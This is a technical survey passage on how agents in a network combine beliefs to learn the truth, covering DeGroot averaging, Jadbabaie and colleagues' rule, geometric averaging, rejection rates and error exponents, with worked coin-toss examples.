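*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two questions that Aaronson left open: when agents can agree using a feasible amount of computation, and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct.

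*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) makes progress on both by requiring less than exact Bayesian reasoning. Two parties, such as a doctor and a predictive model, discuss a new case each day and then learn the outcome. If the days are grouped by the forecast a party heard and the forecast it gave in reply, its forecasts must be right on average within each group. Standard algorithms can meet this condition efficiently. Over enough days, the parties agree within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, which matches Aaronson's bound. The longer they talk before agreeing, the more their final forecasts improve on their initial ones.

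But the two parties can satisfy the condition without pooling all their evidence. In the matching-coins example, if the coins match on half the days, both parties could satisfy it by always forecasting a probability of one half.

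## Proofs for agents who average their neighbors' beliefs

Exact Bayesian agents have to work out where each report came from, which can take an impractical amount of computation. Agents who average what they hear avoid this work, but they count some evidence more than once. They also weight evidence by how much attention its source gets rather than by how informative it is. They can still learn the truth if they keep receiving new signals and apply Bayes' rule to them.

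### DeGroot's model and large crowds

In DeGroot's 1974 model, agents repeatedly average their own and their neighbors' estimates of an unknown number, using fixed weights. Golub and Jackson note that this can be the correct Bayesian response in the first round. If the agents' errors are independent and normally distributed, a Bayesian agent would also take a weighted average, giving more weight to more precise estimates. Keeping the same weights in later rounds is a mistake, because the neighbors' estimates are then partly based on the same evidence.

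If the estimates in a strongly connected network converge, the consensus is the average of the starting estimates, weighted by long-run influence. Golub and Jackson call a growing sequence of networks "wise" if the consensus tends to the true number in probability. They assume that the starting estimates are independent, lie between 0 and 1, have the true number as their expected value, and have variances of at least some fixed σ² > 0. Under these assumptions, they prove that the sequence is wise if and only if the long-run influence of the most influential agent tends to zero.

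This is because individual errors cancel out only if none of them counts too much. Let v₁ be the largest long-run influence. The variance of the consensus is at least v₁²σ², the least that the most influential agent can contribute. It is at most v₁/4, because a number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. Both bounds tend to zero exactly when v₁ does. In a finite network of n agents, v₁ is at least 1/n, so the variance never reaches zero.

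If 1,000 agents each spread their weight equally over themselves and their neighbors, each agent's influence depends on the shape of the network. In a ring, where everyone hears the agent on either side, each agent has an influence of 1/1,000. In a star, where a hub hears everyone and everyone else hears only the hub, the hub's influence is about one third. If all starting estimates have the same variance, the star's consensus is only about as accurate as the plain average of nine estimates, and adding more agents barely helps. The ring reaches a consensus much more slowly but ends up far more accurate. Golub and Jackson point out that wisdom doesn't depend on how fast agents converge.

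When all links run both ways and agents weight their neighbors equally, the only obstacle to wisdom is an agent with a disproportionate number of links. In other networks, a small group can have too much influence because everyone gives it some weight. Suppose each agent outside a group of five commentators places at least 10 percent of their weight on the group. The group's influence is then at least 10 percent of everyone else's combined influence, which is at least one eleventh of the total. At least one commentator therefore has an influence of 1/55 or more, however large the network. Weight that reaches the group indirectly, through intermediaries, can have the same effect.

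Agents who use exact Bayesian updating and act in sequence are harder to mislead than agents who average their neighbors' beliefs. Golub and Jackson compare their result with the work of Acemoglu and coauthors, in which a finite group is excessively influential only if infinitely many other agents receive all their information from it.

Wisdom is also harder to achieve when only some agents have a starting estimate. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* finds that an agent's influence then depends mainly on how many uninformed agents first receive an estimate through it, with well-connected uninformed agents counting more. Suppose only three adjacent agents on a ring of 1,000 have starting estimates. Everyone else first receives an estimate through the two outer agents, so the middle agent's estimate has almost no effect on the consensus. The 2016 draft of *Naive Learning with Uninformed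 Agents* notes that a network can therefore meet Golub and Jackson's condition and still use only a fraction of the available estimates.

### Averaging with new signals in every period

Jadbabaie and colleagues keep DeGroot's averaging but give every agent a new signal in each period. The agent first updates its own belief by Bayes' rule. It then takes a weighted mean of the result and the beliefs that its neighbors held in the previous period. For agent i and hypothesis h, the new belief is

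μᵢ′(h) = aᵢᵢ × μᵢ(h) × ℓᵢ(s given h) / mᵢ(s) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × μⱼ(h).

Here aᵢⱼ is the influence weight that agent i gives to neighbor j, and aᵢᵢ is the weight it gives to its own updated belief, which Jadbabaie and colleagues call its self-reliance. The weights sum to one. The term mᵢ(s) is the probability agent i assigned to signal s before seeing it. If signals carry no information, the rule reduces to DeGroot's. If aᵢᵢ is one, the agent updates by Bayes' rule and ignores its neighbors.

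In the running example, h1 is true, A's coin can't distinguish h1 from h2, and B's can't distinguish h1 from h3. A and B hear each other, and all weights are one half. Both start with probability one third on each hypothesis, and both toss heads in the first two periods.

| | h1 (true) | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own update after the first head | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.222 |
| B's previous belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
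| A's new belief | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.278 |
| A's own update after the second head | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.180 |
| B's belief after the first period | 0.361 | 0.278 | 0.361 |
| A's new belief | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.271 |

After one period, A still considers h1 and h2 equally likely, because B's previous belief reflected no evidence. After two periods, A favors h1 over h2, although A's own coin can never distinguish them.

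A doesn't need to know anything about B's coin to do this. In a larger network, an agent needs to know only its own likelihoods and the weighted average of its neighbors' beliefs. It doesn't need to know how many other agents there are or who hears whom. Averaging also limits the damage from repeated evidence. An agent who multiplies in the likelihood of the same toss twice becomes too confident, but an average can't be higher than the highest belief that goes into it.

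### The theorem and its proof

Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that all agents who follow this rule learn the truth under four conditions:

- The network is strongly connected.
- Every agent has a self-reliance above zero.
- At least one agent gives the true hypothesis a prior above zero.
- No false hypothesis is observationally equivalent to the truth for every agent.

The last condition is global identifiability. The model also assumes finitely many hypotheses and signals, correct likelihoods, and signals that are independent over time.

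The proof follows the average belief in the truth across the network. It can't simply add up log-likelihood ratios, as the proof for one agent does, because each round of averaging mixes in neighbors' beliefs.

1. Bayes' rule multiplies an agent's belief in the truth by ℓ(s)/m(s), the true probability of the signal divided by the agent's forecast. Under the true hypothesis, the mean of this factor is 1 + Σ (ℓ(s) − m(s))²/m(s). It is therefore above one whenever the forecast is wrong. A's first forecast of heads, for example, is 0.6 when the true chance is 0.7, so the factor has a mean of about 1.042.
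2. Take the average of all agents' beliefs in the truth, weighted by long-run influence. Exchanging beliefs leaves this average unchanged, because long-run influence already accounts for who listens to whom. The agents' own signals can only raise it in expectation. A quantity that never falls in expectation and can't exceed one must converge with probability one.
3. The expected rise per period therefore tends to zero. Every agent has positive long-run influence and positive self-reliance, so each one's contribution to the rise must vanish. This means that the agent's forecasts of its next signal become correct, unless its belief in the truth tends to zero.
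4. The influence-weighted average of the logarithms of these beliefs also never falls in expectation, and it can't exceed zero, so it converges to a finite number. If any agent's belief in the truth tended to zero, its logarithm would drag this average down to minus infinity. All agents' forecasts of their next signals therefore become correct.
5. Forecasts of longer runs of signals become correct too. Otherwise the next signal would disturb the agent's forecasts again.
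6. An agent with correct forecasts of every finite run must give up any hypothesis that its own signals can exclude. A particular sequence of seven heads and three tails has probability 0.00222 under h1 and h2, but only 0.00035 under h3. A's forecast for this sequence can approach 0.00222 only if A's belief in h3 tends to zero.
7. A's new belief in h3 always includes half of B's previous belief in h3. Since A's belief tends to zero, B's must as well. By the same argument, B's coin excludes h2 for both agents, so only h1 is left.

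Step 5 is the hardest to see. The agent from earlier is split evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, so it correctly forecasts heads with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, a head would raise its next forecast to 0.714, and a tail would lower it to 0.667. The neighbors' previous beliefs are the same whichever way the coin lands, so they can't cancel both changes. The agent's forecasts can remain correct only if its signals stop changing them. Molavi and Jadbabaie found this extension from the next signal to any finite run of signals.

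In step 7, the argument goes from a listener to the agents it hears, whereas in the proof for exact Bayesian agents it goes from a speaker to its listeners. A can't inform B merely by listening to it. But if nothing from A ever reached B, B's belief in h3 would keep feeding into A's, and A's forecasts would never become correct. Strong connectivity rules this out in step 3 by ensuring that every agent has positive long-run influence. Repeating the argument around the ring of seven agents shows that every agent excludes all seven false hypotheses.

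Unlike in DeGroot's model, a very influential agent can't prevent learning. Jadbabaie and colleagues describe a network where one agent with uninformative signals strongly influences everyone, including the only agent with informative signals. The informed agent directly influences only a few others, and only slightly. Everyone still learns the truth, because new evidence keeps arriving while the influence of the starting beliefs fades. The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes, which depends on both the network and the signals.

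### One agent with a positive prior is enough

Unlike an exact Bayesian agent, an agent who uses linear averaging can recover from a prior of zero on the truth.

Suppose A starts with a belief of zero in h1 and one half in each of h2 and h3, while B starts with one third in each hypothesis. If A's first toss is heads, Bayes' rule alone gives A beliefs of 0, 0.636 and 0.364 in h1, h2 and h3. After averaging with B's prior, A's beliefs are 0.167, 0.485 and 0.348. Later evidence can then raise A's belief in h1.

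If one agent in a strongly connected network of n agents gives the truth a positive probability at the start, every agent does so within n − 1 periods. That agent may be at the edge of the network and have little influence, and most of the others may not know it exists. If all agents give the truth a prior of zero, however, nobody can learn it.

The theorem for exact Bayesian agents requires a shared full-support prior and evidence that separates every pair of hypotheses. These requirements are weaker for averaging agents, whose priors may differ and whose evidence only needs to distinguish the truth from the other hypotheses.

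The drawback is that averaging can also restore an agent's belief in a false hypothesis it has just disproved. If an agent sees a signal that is impossible under some hypothesis, Bayes' rule reduces its belief in that hypothesis to zero. Averaging immediately raises the belief again if any neighbor still considers the hypothesis possible, whereas an exact agent would keep it at zero.

### What happens when listening goes one way

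Jadbabaie and colleagues show with a two-agent example that this drawback can prevent learning. One agent's coin always lands heads under the true hypothesis and always tails under the only false one. The other's coin carries no information. The informed agent listens to the uninformed one, who listens to nobody, so the network isn't strongly connected.

Suppose both agents start with even odds and the informed agent uses weights of one half. Its first toss disproves the false hypothesis, so its own update gives that hypothesis a probability of zero. Averaging with the other agent's 0.5 raises the probability to 0.25. This repeats in every later period because the uninformed agent's belief never changes. The informed agent remains only 75 percent sure of the truth and keeps forecasting tails with probability 0.25, although its coin never lands tails.

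If the informed agent ignored the uninformed one, it would know the truth after one toss. An exact Bayesian agent would too, even if it listened, because it would not let an uninformative report overrule conclusive evidence. The problem would also be solved if the agents listened to each other. If the uninformed agent gave the informed one a weight of one half, both agents' beliefs in the false hypothesis would eventually shrink by about 19 percent per period.

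Strong connectivity is sufficient, but some networks without it also work. If the uninformed agent listens to the informed one and not the other way around, both learn the truth. Molavi and Jadbabaie identify the general condition. They call a group of agents closed if its members hear nobody outside it, and minimal if it contains no smaller closed group. A strongly connected network has only one minimal closed group, which is the whole network. All agents learn the truth if every minimal closed group meets two conditions:

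- At least one member gives the truth a positive prior.
- For every false hypothesis, some member with positive self-reliance can tell it from the truth.

Agents outside these groups then learn by listening to them, directly or through others, and need no informative signals of their own. Members of a closed group who have no useful evidence can also give all their weight to neighbors, as long as the members whose evidence the group needs don't ignore their own signals.

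The second condition is close to necessary. If a closed group can't exclude some false hypothesis and at least one member starts with a positive belief in it, some agents never learn the truth. A network may contain several closed groups, which Molavi and Jadbabaie describe as islands. On each island, either everyone learns the truth or nobody does. If some island lacks the evidence to learn it, agents on different islands generally won't agree.

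When the condition fails, averaging can fail where exact reasoning succeeds, even in the running example. Suppose B still hears A, but A stops listening to B. A is then a closed group and stays evenly split between h1 and h2. An exact B would still learn the truth, since its own coin excludes h2 and A's reports exclude h3. An averaging B with weights of one half would not, because it takes in half of A's belief in h2 every period. In the long run, its own belief in h2 can't fall below 0.25, however many tosses contradict h2.

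### Networks that change over time

Fixed networks and weights are a strong assumption, because communication links can fail and people may stop talking for a while. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity* (Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri, 2020) extends the theorem to networks that change at random. Earlier results on changing networks mostly required the links to form a strongly connected network over every interval of some fixed length. This paper allows arbitrarily long periods in which the links don't form such a network.

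One of their examples has two agents with changing weights. Applied to A and B, it works as follows.

- In even periods, A uses only its own update, while B averages its own update equally with A's previous belief.
- In odd periods, B uses only its own update. With probability one half, A replaces its belief with B's previous one. Otherwise A hears nothing and uses its own update.

A never hears B in an even period, and the link can fail for any number of odd periods in a row. With probability one, it will eventually fail 100 times in a row, and later 1,000 times in a row. But successful exchanges also keep happening, and both agents learn the truth.

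For larger networks, the theorem of Parasnis and colleagues assumes that intervals of good communication keep recurring. During such an interval, each agent's belief must reach a set of agents who together can rule out every hypothesis that the whole network can rule out. Those agents must also give enough weight to their own signals. The intervals have bounded length, but the gaps between them can grow without limit. The intervals need only be likely enough that infinitely many occur with probability one.

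This condition requires beliefs to flow toward the agents with evidence, which may seem backward. The reason is the same as in step 7 of the proof for fixed networks. If an agent still believes a false hypothesis, that belief reaches a second agent whose signals contradict it, and makes the second agent's forecasts wrong. So if the agents with evidence forecast correctly, the false belief must have disappeared among the other agents too.

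The well-informed agents must also be able to influence everyone else. Parasnis and colleagues let each agent's long-run influence change from period to period, but require it to stay above some fixed positive level. This only needs to hold for the average weights in each period. In the example with A and B, each agent's influence alternates between one third and two thirds. The theorem also requires at least one agent with a positive prior on the truth, whose belief can reach the others early on.

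Parasnis and colleagues also prove that everyone's beliefs converge to a consensus even without global identifiability. This holds if the links form a strongly connected network over every interval of some fixed length, agents always keep some weight on their own updates, no positive weight falls below a fixed minimum, and at least one agent gives the truth a positive prior. In the matching-coins example, two averaging agents with different priors would thus come to agree on the probability that the coins match, although neither would have learned anything about it.

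These results don't cover every way a network can change. Jadbabaie and colleagues warn that disagreements may persist if agents gradually stop influencing one another. The learning theorem of Parasnis and colleagues also assumes that changes in the network are independent of the agents' signals. It therefore applies when links fail by accident, but not when agents stop listening to neighbors they disagree with.

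## Geometric averaging and the speed of learning

It is much easier to calculate how fast agents learn if they average log-odds instead of probabilities. This is geometric averaging, which Bordignon and colleagues treat as the traditional form of social learning. In every period, each agent takes two steps:

1. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using its newest signal, and sends the result to the agents who hear it.
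2. It takes a weighted geometric mean of its own updated belief and those of its neighbors, then rescales the result to sum to one.

If ψⱼ(h) is agent j's updated belief in hypothesis h, and aᵢⱼ is the influence weight that agent i gives to agent j, then agent i's new belief in h is proportional to

ψ₁(h)^(aᵢ₁) × ψ₂(h)^(aᵢ₂) × … × ψₙ(h)^(aᵢₙ).

Suppose A and B from the running example use weights of one half and both toss heads in the first period. A's log-odds of h1 over h3 rise by 0.56 while B's stay at zero, so both agents have 0.28 after averaging. The log-odds of h1 over h2 change in the same way, with the agents' roles reversed. Both agents then give h1 a probability of 0.398 and each false hypothesis 0.301. After a second head each, these probabilities become 0.467 and 0.267. An observer of both coins would reach the same beliefs after one head from each, because averaging passes every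 toss to both agents but gives it only half the weight it should have.

### The rejection rate

The rejection rate is the exponential rate at which belief in a false hypothesis shrinks. Lalitha and colleagues derive it for geometric averaging as follows.

1. Let Lᵢ(t) be agent i's log-odds of the truth over one false hypothesis after t periods, and let Xⱼ(t) be the log-likelihood ratio of agent j's signal in period t. The rescaling cancels in the log-odds, which leaves Lᵢ(t) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × (Lⱼ(t − 1) + Xⱼ(t)).
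2. Each Lⱼ(t − 1) follows the same formula, so one can keep substituting until only signals and priors remain. The newest signals have gone through one round of averaging and count with the weights in the matrix W. Signals from the period before have gone through two rounds and count with the weights in W², and so on.
3. These powers settle down. Take the earlier weights that gave A four times B's influence. In A's log-odds, a toss by B first counts with weight 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175. In B's own log-odds it counts with weight 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3. Both sequences tend to 0.2, which is B's long-run influence.
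4. All but the most recent signals therefore count almost exactly in proportion to the long-run influence of the agents who received them. The recent signals and the priors make a negligible difference to Lᵢ(t)/t when t is large. By the law of large numbers, Lᵢ(t)/t tends with probability one to

R = v₁D₁ + v₂D₂ + … + vₙDₙ,

where vⱼ is agent j's long-run influence and Dⱼ is the KL divergence of its signals. Belief in the false hypothesis shrinks at rate R, which is the same for every agent.

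Global identifiability is enough because it makes at least one Dⱼ positive for every false hypothesis. Every vⱼ is also positive in a strongly connected network, so the formula gives every false hypothesis a positive rejection rate. The result holds even if two agents swap beliefs in every period. The powers of W then never converge, but their averages over time do, and beliefs fluctuate more widely around the same trend.

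The table applies the formula to the running example, where the KL divergence is 0.184 for A against h3 and for B against h2, and zero otherwise. The last column shows how long it takes on average to go from even odds to a thousand to one against both false hypotheses.

| | Rate against h2 | Rate against h3 | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0.184 | never |
| Equal influence | 0.092 | 0.092 | 75 |
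| Influence of 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B | 0.037 | 0.147 | 188 |
| One observer who sees both coins | 0.184 | 0.184 | 38 |

Joining the network slows A down against h3, but it is the only way for A to reject h2 at all.

By this measure, geometric averaging is faster than linear averaging. Lalitha and colleagues point out that the worst-case rate of the linear rule studied by Jadbabaie and coauthors is at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the geometric rule's. The reason is clearest when one agent has almost ruled out a hypothesis and another has no evidence. If their beliefs in it are 0.000001 and 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.25, but the geometric mean is about 0.0007 before rescaling.

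Agents who average geometrically still learn the true hypothesis only if the network is suitable. Suppose A stops listening to B and stays evenly split between h1 and h2. If B still gives A a weight of one half, B loses half of its accumulated evidence against h2 in every period. Once both agents have rejected h3, B's belief in h2 keeps moving between 0.36 and 0.67.

### The veto of a zero belief

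A geometric mean is zero if any belief with a positive weight is zero. Once one agent gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, its listeners do the same in the next period, and in a strongly connected network of n agents, everyone does so within n − 1 periods. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, therefore require all agents to give a positive prior to at least one of the hypotheses that best fit the group's evidence. Linear averaging required only one agent with a positive prior on the truth, whereas under geometric averaging any agent with a zero prior on the truth prevents everyone from learning it, however little influence that agent has.

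The veto also has an advantage, because the averaging then cannot weaken conclusive evidence. In the example where linear averaging left an informed agent only 75 percent sure of the truth, geometric averaging would keep that agent's belief in the false hypothesis at zero from the first toss on.

Rounding can accidentally set a belief to zero. Lalitha and colleagues simulated their six radar sensors with limits on how precisely they could report beliefs. With 12 bits per hypothesis, the sensors found the target in all 500 runs. With 8 bits, any belief below about 0.002 was rounded to zero. That threshold is an eighth of the 1/64 that a uniform prior would give each location. In one run, early noise pushed the belief in the true location below the threshold, and the network settled on a wrong one. With 12 bits, the network found the right location from the same signals. More bits make such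 accidents rarer, but Lalitha and colleagues leave open how many are needed to ensure learning.

### Who should have influence

If one agent has all the evidence, the rejection rate is highest when that agent has the most influence. Lalitha and colleagues simulated 25 agents on a five-by-five grid, each spreading its weight equally over its neighbors. Only one agent was informed. The central agent has four neighbors and a corner agent has two, so the central agent has twice the influence. The formula therefore gives twice the rejection rate when the informed agent is at the center rather than in a corner, and the rate was also higher at the center in the simulation. *Distributed Detection* concludes that a designer who wants fast learning should give the most informative signals to the most central agents, while an adversary would give them to the least central.

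The advice changes when each agent can reject a hypothesis that no other agent can. Belief in the truth then approaches one only as fast as the slowest rejection allows. In the ring of seven agents, agent 1 has the smallest KL divergence, 0.13, so with equal influence the slowest rate is 0.13/7, or about 0.019. The slowest rate is highest when all seven rates are equal, which requires influence in inverse proportion to KL divergence, so the agent with the weakest evidence needs the most influence. Giving agent 1 61 percent of the influence and agent 7 only 4 percent raises the slowest rate to 0.080.

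### How long the agents need

The rejection rate describes the long run and doesn't guarantee anything by a particular period. *Distributed Detection* gives such a guarantee for a close variant of the rule, in which agents average first and then add their own newest signal at full strength. Let g be the spectral gap of the network, explained below, R the smallest rejection rate, m the number of hypotheses, and B a bound on the size of any log-likelihood. If agents start with uniform priors, then after t periods, with probability at least 1 − δ,

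log(1 − belief in the truth) ≤ −R × t + B × √(2t × log(m/δ)) + 8B × log(n)/g + log(m).

The first term on the right is the steady progress expected from the rejection rate. The square-root term allows for unlucky signals, and because it grows more slowly than t, the first term eventually outweighs it. The next term is a one-time delay while evidence spreads through the network, and the last reflects the number of hypotheses to eliminate.

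The spectral gap measures how quickly the powers of the weight matrix converge. It equals one minus the second-largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. In the example with influences of 0.8 and 0.2, that value is one half, so the gap is also one half and the distance from the final weights halves every period. A larger gap shortens the delay but does not change the rejection rate.

The delay term depends strongly on the shape of the network. Take 100 agents who each keep half their weight for themselves and spread the rest equally over their neighbors. The gap is 0.5 in a star, about 0.05 in a square grid that wraps around at the edges, and about 0.001 in a ring. The delay term is therefore about 500 times larger in the ring than in the star. Ignoring logarithms, as the number of agents n grows, the delay stays constant in a star, grows like n in a grid, and grows like n² in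 a ring. But the star's hub has half of all the influence, so if its signals are uninformative, every rejection rate is only about half as high as in the ring.

Agents can sometimes increase the gap without changing anyone's influence, by changing the weight they put on their own beliefs. Two agents who swap beliefs in every period have a gap of zero. If each instead puts half the weight on its own belief, the gap rises to its maximum of one.

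*Distributed Detection* tested these ideas on its network of 50 agents and 51 hypotheses, and all the agents learned the truth. The paper also added up the KL divergence over time between each agent's beliefs and those of an expert who sees every signal. Weights with the best possible gap reduced this total for all four agents shown. In a symmetric version of the network, removing 50 random links one after another made the total after 300 periods rise almost steadily. The expert also weights signals by the influence of the agents who receive them, so the total divergence doesn't include what the group loses by averaging evidence instead of adding it up.

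Nedić and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for two-way networks that change over time, with weights that give all agents equal influence. After a delay that depends on the network, belief in a false hypothesis shrinks at a rate of at least half the average KL divergence. With standard weights, the delay may grow like n² log n, where n is the number of agents. They also propose a faster rule for fixed networks, which reduces the delay to n log n. Each agent remembers the previous period's beliefs and extrapolates from the change since then, leaving out the effect of the latest signals to avoid exaggerating them. This rule requires the agents to know roughly how many of them there are.

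These bounds are very loose. For A and B with weights of one half, the bound in *Distributed Detection* guarantees 99 percent belief in the truth, with probability 0.95, only after about 1,660 periods. A normal approximation to the coin tosses gives roughly 120. The bounds are more useful for showing how the delay depends on the size and shape of a network than for predicting when a particular group will learn the truth.

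Lalitha and colleagues also calculate how fast the probability of unusually slow learning falls over time. When A and B have equal influence, the probability that they have rejected h3 at less than half the expected rate falls roughly as exp(−0.012t). A simpler bound, which uses only the largest possible log-likelihood ratio, gives exp(−0.002t). Both describe the limit of large t, so unlike the other two results, they don't guarantee anything by a given period.

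### A faster rule that takes the minimum

Averaging dilutes the evidence of a well-informed agent when most of the others know little. Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, propose a rule that avoids this. Each agent keeps a private belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule from its own signals alone, and a shared belief, which it exchanges with its neighbors. For each hypothesis, the agent takes the smallest of its private belief, its own previous shared belief, and its neighbors' previous shared beliefs. It then rescales these values to sum to one across hypotheses, which gives its new shared belief.

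If A and B both toss heads twice, A's private beliefs in h1, h2 and h3 are 0.430, 0.430 and 0.140. A's previous shared beliefs are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.250, and B's are 0.375, 0.250 and 0.375. The lowest values for each hypothesis are 0.375, 0.250 and 0.140, which become 0.490, 0.327 and 0.183 after rescaling. A now favors h1 because it has adopted B's doubts about h2 and kept its own about h3.

Mitra and colleagues prove that every agent rejects each false hypothesis at a rate no lower than the largest KL divergence of any single agent. In the running example, this bound is 0.184 against both h2 and h3, twice the rate of geometric averaging with equal influence. The proof also has to rule out that agents spread low beliefs in the truth. Private beliefs in the truth eventually stay above some positive level. The minimums sum to at most one, so rescaling them to sum to one never lowers them.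 From some period on, shared beliefs in the truth therefore never fall below a fixed positive level.

In one simulation, only one agent had evidence to distinguish two hypotheses, with a KL divergence of 0.087. With five agents, geometric averaging rejected the false hypothesis at a fifth of this value, and the formula gives a tenth for ten agents. The minimum rule kept the full rate of 0.087 in both cases. Mitra and colleagues concluded that this rule strictly improves on all existing rules.

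### Why a high rejection rate can mislead

Scala and colleagues reject this conclusion because any rule can be adjusted to give any rejection rate. If agents raise their final beliefs to a power b above one and rescale them, they multiply all their log-odds, and therefore the rejection rate, by b. With equal influence, A and B reject false hypotheses at a rate of 0.092. Raising their beliefs to the fourth power would increase the rate to 0.368, twice that of an observer who sees both coins. But the agents would have no new evidence, and each would rank the hypotheses in the same order as before.

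Agents can have a high rejection rate even when they discard information. In one of Scala and colleagues' examples, each agent reduces a numerical measurement to a single bit, recording whether it was above some threshold. With a large enough power, these agents have a higher rejection rate than a central observer who applies Bayes' rule to all the original measurements, but they still make more mistakes.

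The rejection rate is an average, so it doesn't measure how much beliefs fluctuate. A rule with a higher rate will eventually give more belief to the truth than a rule with a lower rate in almost every run, but the time this takes varies from run to run. It took about 25 periods in one simulation by Scala and colleagues and about 130 in another. Until then, agents using the rule with the higher rate could be confident in a false hypothesis. Scala and colleagues therefore compare rules by their error probability, the chance that the hypothesis an agent rates highest at a given time is false.

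A and B can reject false hypotheses more slowly than the observer who sees both coins without making more mistakes. With weights of one half and uniform priors, their log-odds are always exactly half the observer's, so they reject false hypotheses at half the rate. But they rank the hypotheses as the observer does in every period, so they make exactly the same mistakes. With influences of 0.8 and 0.2, the rates of rejecting h2 and h3 differ by a factor of four. When h1 is true, though, the error probability still shrinks at about 0.048 per period, the same as for the observer. This is because only A's tosses help distinguish h1 from h3, and multiplying the sum of their evidence by 0.5 or 0.8 doesn't change which hypothesis it favors.

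The advice about influence needs correcting for the same reason. In the ring of seven, giving agent 1 more influence makes everyone confident sooner but has little effect on how soon the truth ranks first. When several agents have evidence about the same pair of hypotheses, raising the rejection rate can even make the error probability fall more slowly. Suppose two agents have independent, normally distributed signals with KL divergences of 0.3 and 0.1. Giving all the influence to the better-informed agent raises the rejection rate to 0.3, from 0.2 under equal influence. But the error probability then shrinks at a rate of 0.075 instead of 0.1, because the group ignores the other agent's signals. A log-likelihood ratio already reflects how informative a signal is, so the group doesn't need to give the better source more weight.

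The error exponent is the rate at which the error probability shrinks. If signals are independent across agents, geometric averaging with equal influence has the same error exponent as the best central decision. A thousand equally informed agents then learn a thousand times as fast as one. By contrast, agents who see only each other's actions can't learn much faster than a handful who share their signals. If influence is unequal, agents can correct for it by raising each likelihood to the power 1/vⱼ before they update. With influences of 0.8 and 0.2, A would use a power of 1.25 and B a power of 5.

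### A gap that time doesn't close

Two rules with the same error exponent can still differ in how often they fail. If one has an error probability of exp(−Et) and the other twice that, both shrink at rate E, but one agent will always make twice as many mistakes as the other. Scala and colleagues calculate this factor exactly for two hypotheses and independent, normally distributed signals. For geometric averaging with equal influence, the ratio of agent i's error probability to that of the best central decision tends to

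exp(εᵢ) × cosh( (ξ − S)/2 ).

Here ξ is the log-odds of the true prior, from which nature draws the true hypothesis, and S is the sum of all the agents' initial log-odds. The function cosh(x) is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, which is one when x is zero and larger otherwise. The network error εᵢ is

εᵢ = ¼ × Σₖ Σⱼ ( [Wᵏ]ᵢⱼ/vⱼ − 1 )² × Dⱼ,

where k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and j over all agents.

The network error measures how far agent i's weights on recent signals are from the correct weights. Old signals have the right weights, but there are always recent signals that haven't spread properly yet. Suppose an agent weighted everything correctly except that it never had the signals from the latest s periods. Its error probability would be exp(−E(t − s)), which is exp(Es) times the best possible one, and the formula gives exactly this factor. The network error vanishes only in special cases, such as a network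 where everyone hears everyone and uses equal weights.

In a simulated network of ten agents, the network error εᵢ was 0.038 for a central agent and 0.382 for a peripheral one. In the long run, the central agent errs about 4 percent more often than the best centralized decision, and the peripheral agent about 47 percent more often. When Scala and colleagues removed one link and made several others one-way, the central agent's network error rose to 0.117, but the peripheral agent's fell to 0.309. The spectral gap is a single number for the whole network, so it can't show such differences between agents.

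The other factor comes from the priors. Averaging divides the evidence of n agents by n but leaves a shared prior at full strength, so the prior counts n times as much as it should. If ten agents all start from the correct prior of 0.65 and 0.35, their error probability is about eight times higher than it would be without this effect, and this ratio persists over time. They would do better to start from a deliberately wrong prior, the correct one raised to the power 1/10, or equivalently to raise the likelihoods to the power 10. Uniform initial beliefs would also be much better than the correct prior, with a factor of about 1.05.

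The exact formula doesn't cover linear averaging or the minimum rule, so Scala and colleagues simulated both on a problem with three hypotheses. The error probability shrank more slowly under both rules than under geometric averaging. They also tried a star network whose hub had all the evidence, where the minimum rule should do well because averaging would dilute the hub's evidence. Under the minimum rule, the hub made as few mistakes as possible, but the agents around it made more. With geometric averaging and suitable weights and priors, those agents can match the hub exactly, because dilution makes them less confident without changing which hypothesis they favor.

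## Which ways of combining beliefs lead to the truth

Agents could combine beliefs in many ways besides linear and geometric averaging. In a model by Molavi and colleagues, each agent first combines its own previous belief with those of its neighbors, then uses Bayes' rule to update the result on its newest signal. Molavi and colleagues list properties that a rule for the first step might have and work out which rules have them.

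### Properties that force geometric or linear averaging

Imperfect recall means that an agent uses only the latest beliefs. If B reports a belief of 0.6 in h1, A responds the same way whether B's previous report was 0.5 or 0.7. An exact Bayesian agent would compare the two reports to find out what B had just learned.

Label neutrality means that renaming the hypotheses doesn't change how beliefs are combined. A doctor violates it if she gives a colleague's opinion more weight when he suspects an infection than when he suspects a tumor, even if he specializes in infections.

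Monotonicity means that an agent becomes more confident in a hypothesis when one neighbor does, as long as that neighbor's belief in every other hypothesis stays the same or falls and nobody else's beliefs change. Taking the median of three beliefs violates this, because the median stays the same if the highest belief rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that an agent's new odds between two hypotheses depend only on the odds that it and its neighbors gave between those two. Linear averaging violates it. Suppose one agent's beliefs in h1, h2 and h3 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The linear mean with equal weights is 0.35 for both h1 and h2, so the odds between them are even. Now suppose the second agent rules out h3 and learns nothing else, which changes its beliefs to 0.2, 0.8 and 0. It still considers h2 four times as likely as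 h1, but the linear mean is now 0.4 for h1 and 0.55 for h2, so the odds of h1 over h2 fall to 0.73. Under geometric averaging, the odds are √(2 × ¼), or 0.71, both before and after.

Molavi and colleagues prove that if there are at least three hypotheses, only one kind of continuous rule has these four properties.

1. By imperfect recall and independence of irrelevant alternatives, the new log-odds between two hypotheses are some function g of everyone's latest log-odds between them. By label neutrality, g is the same for every pair.
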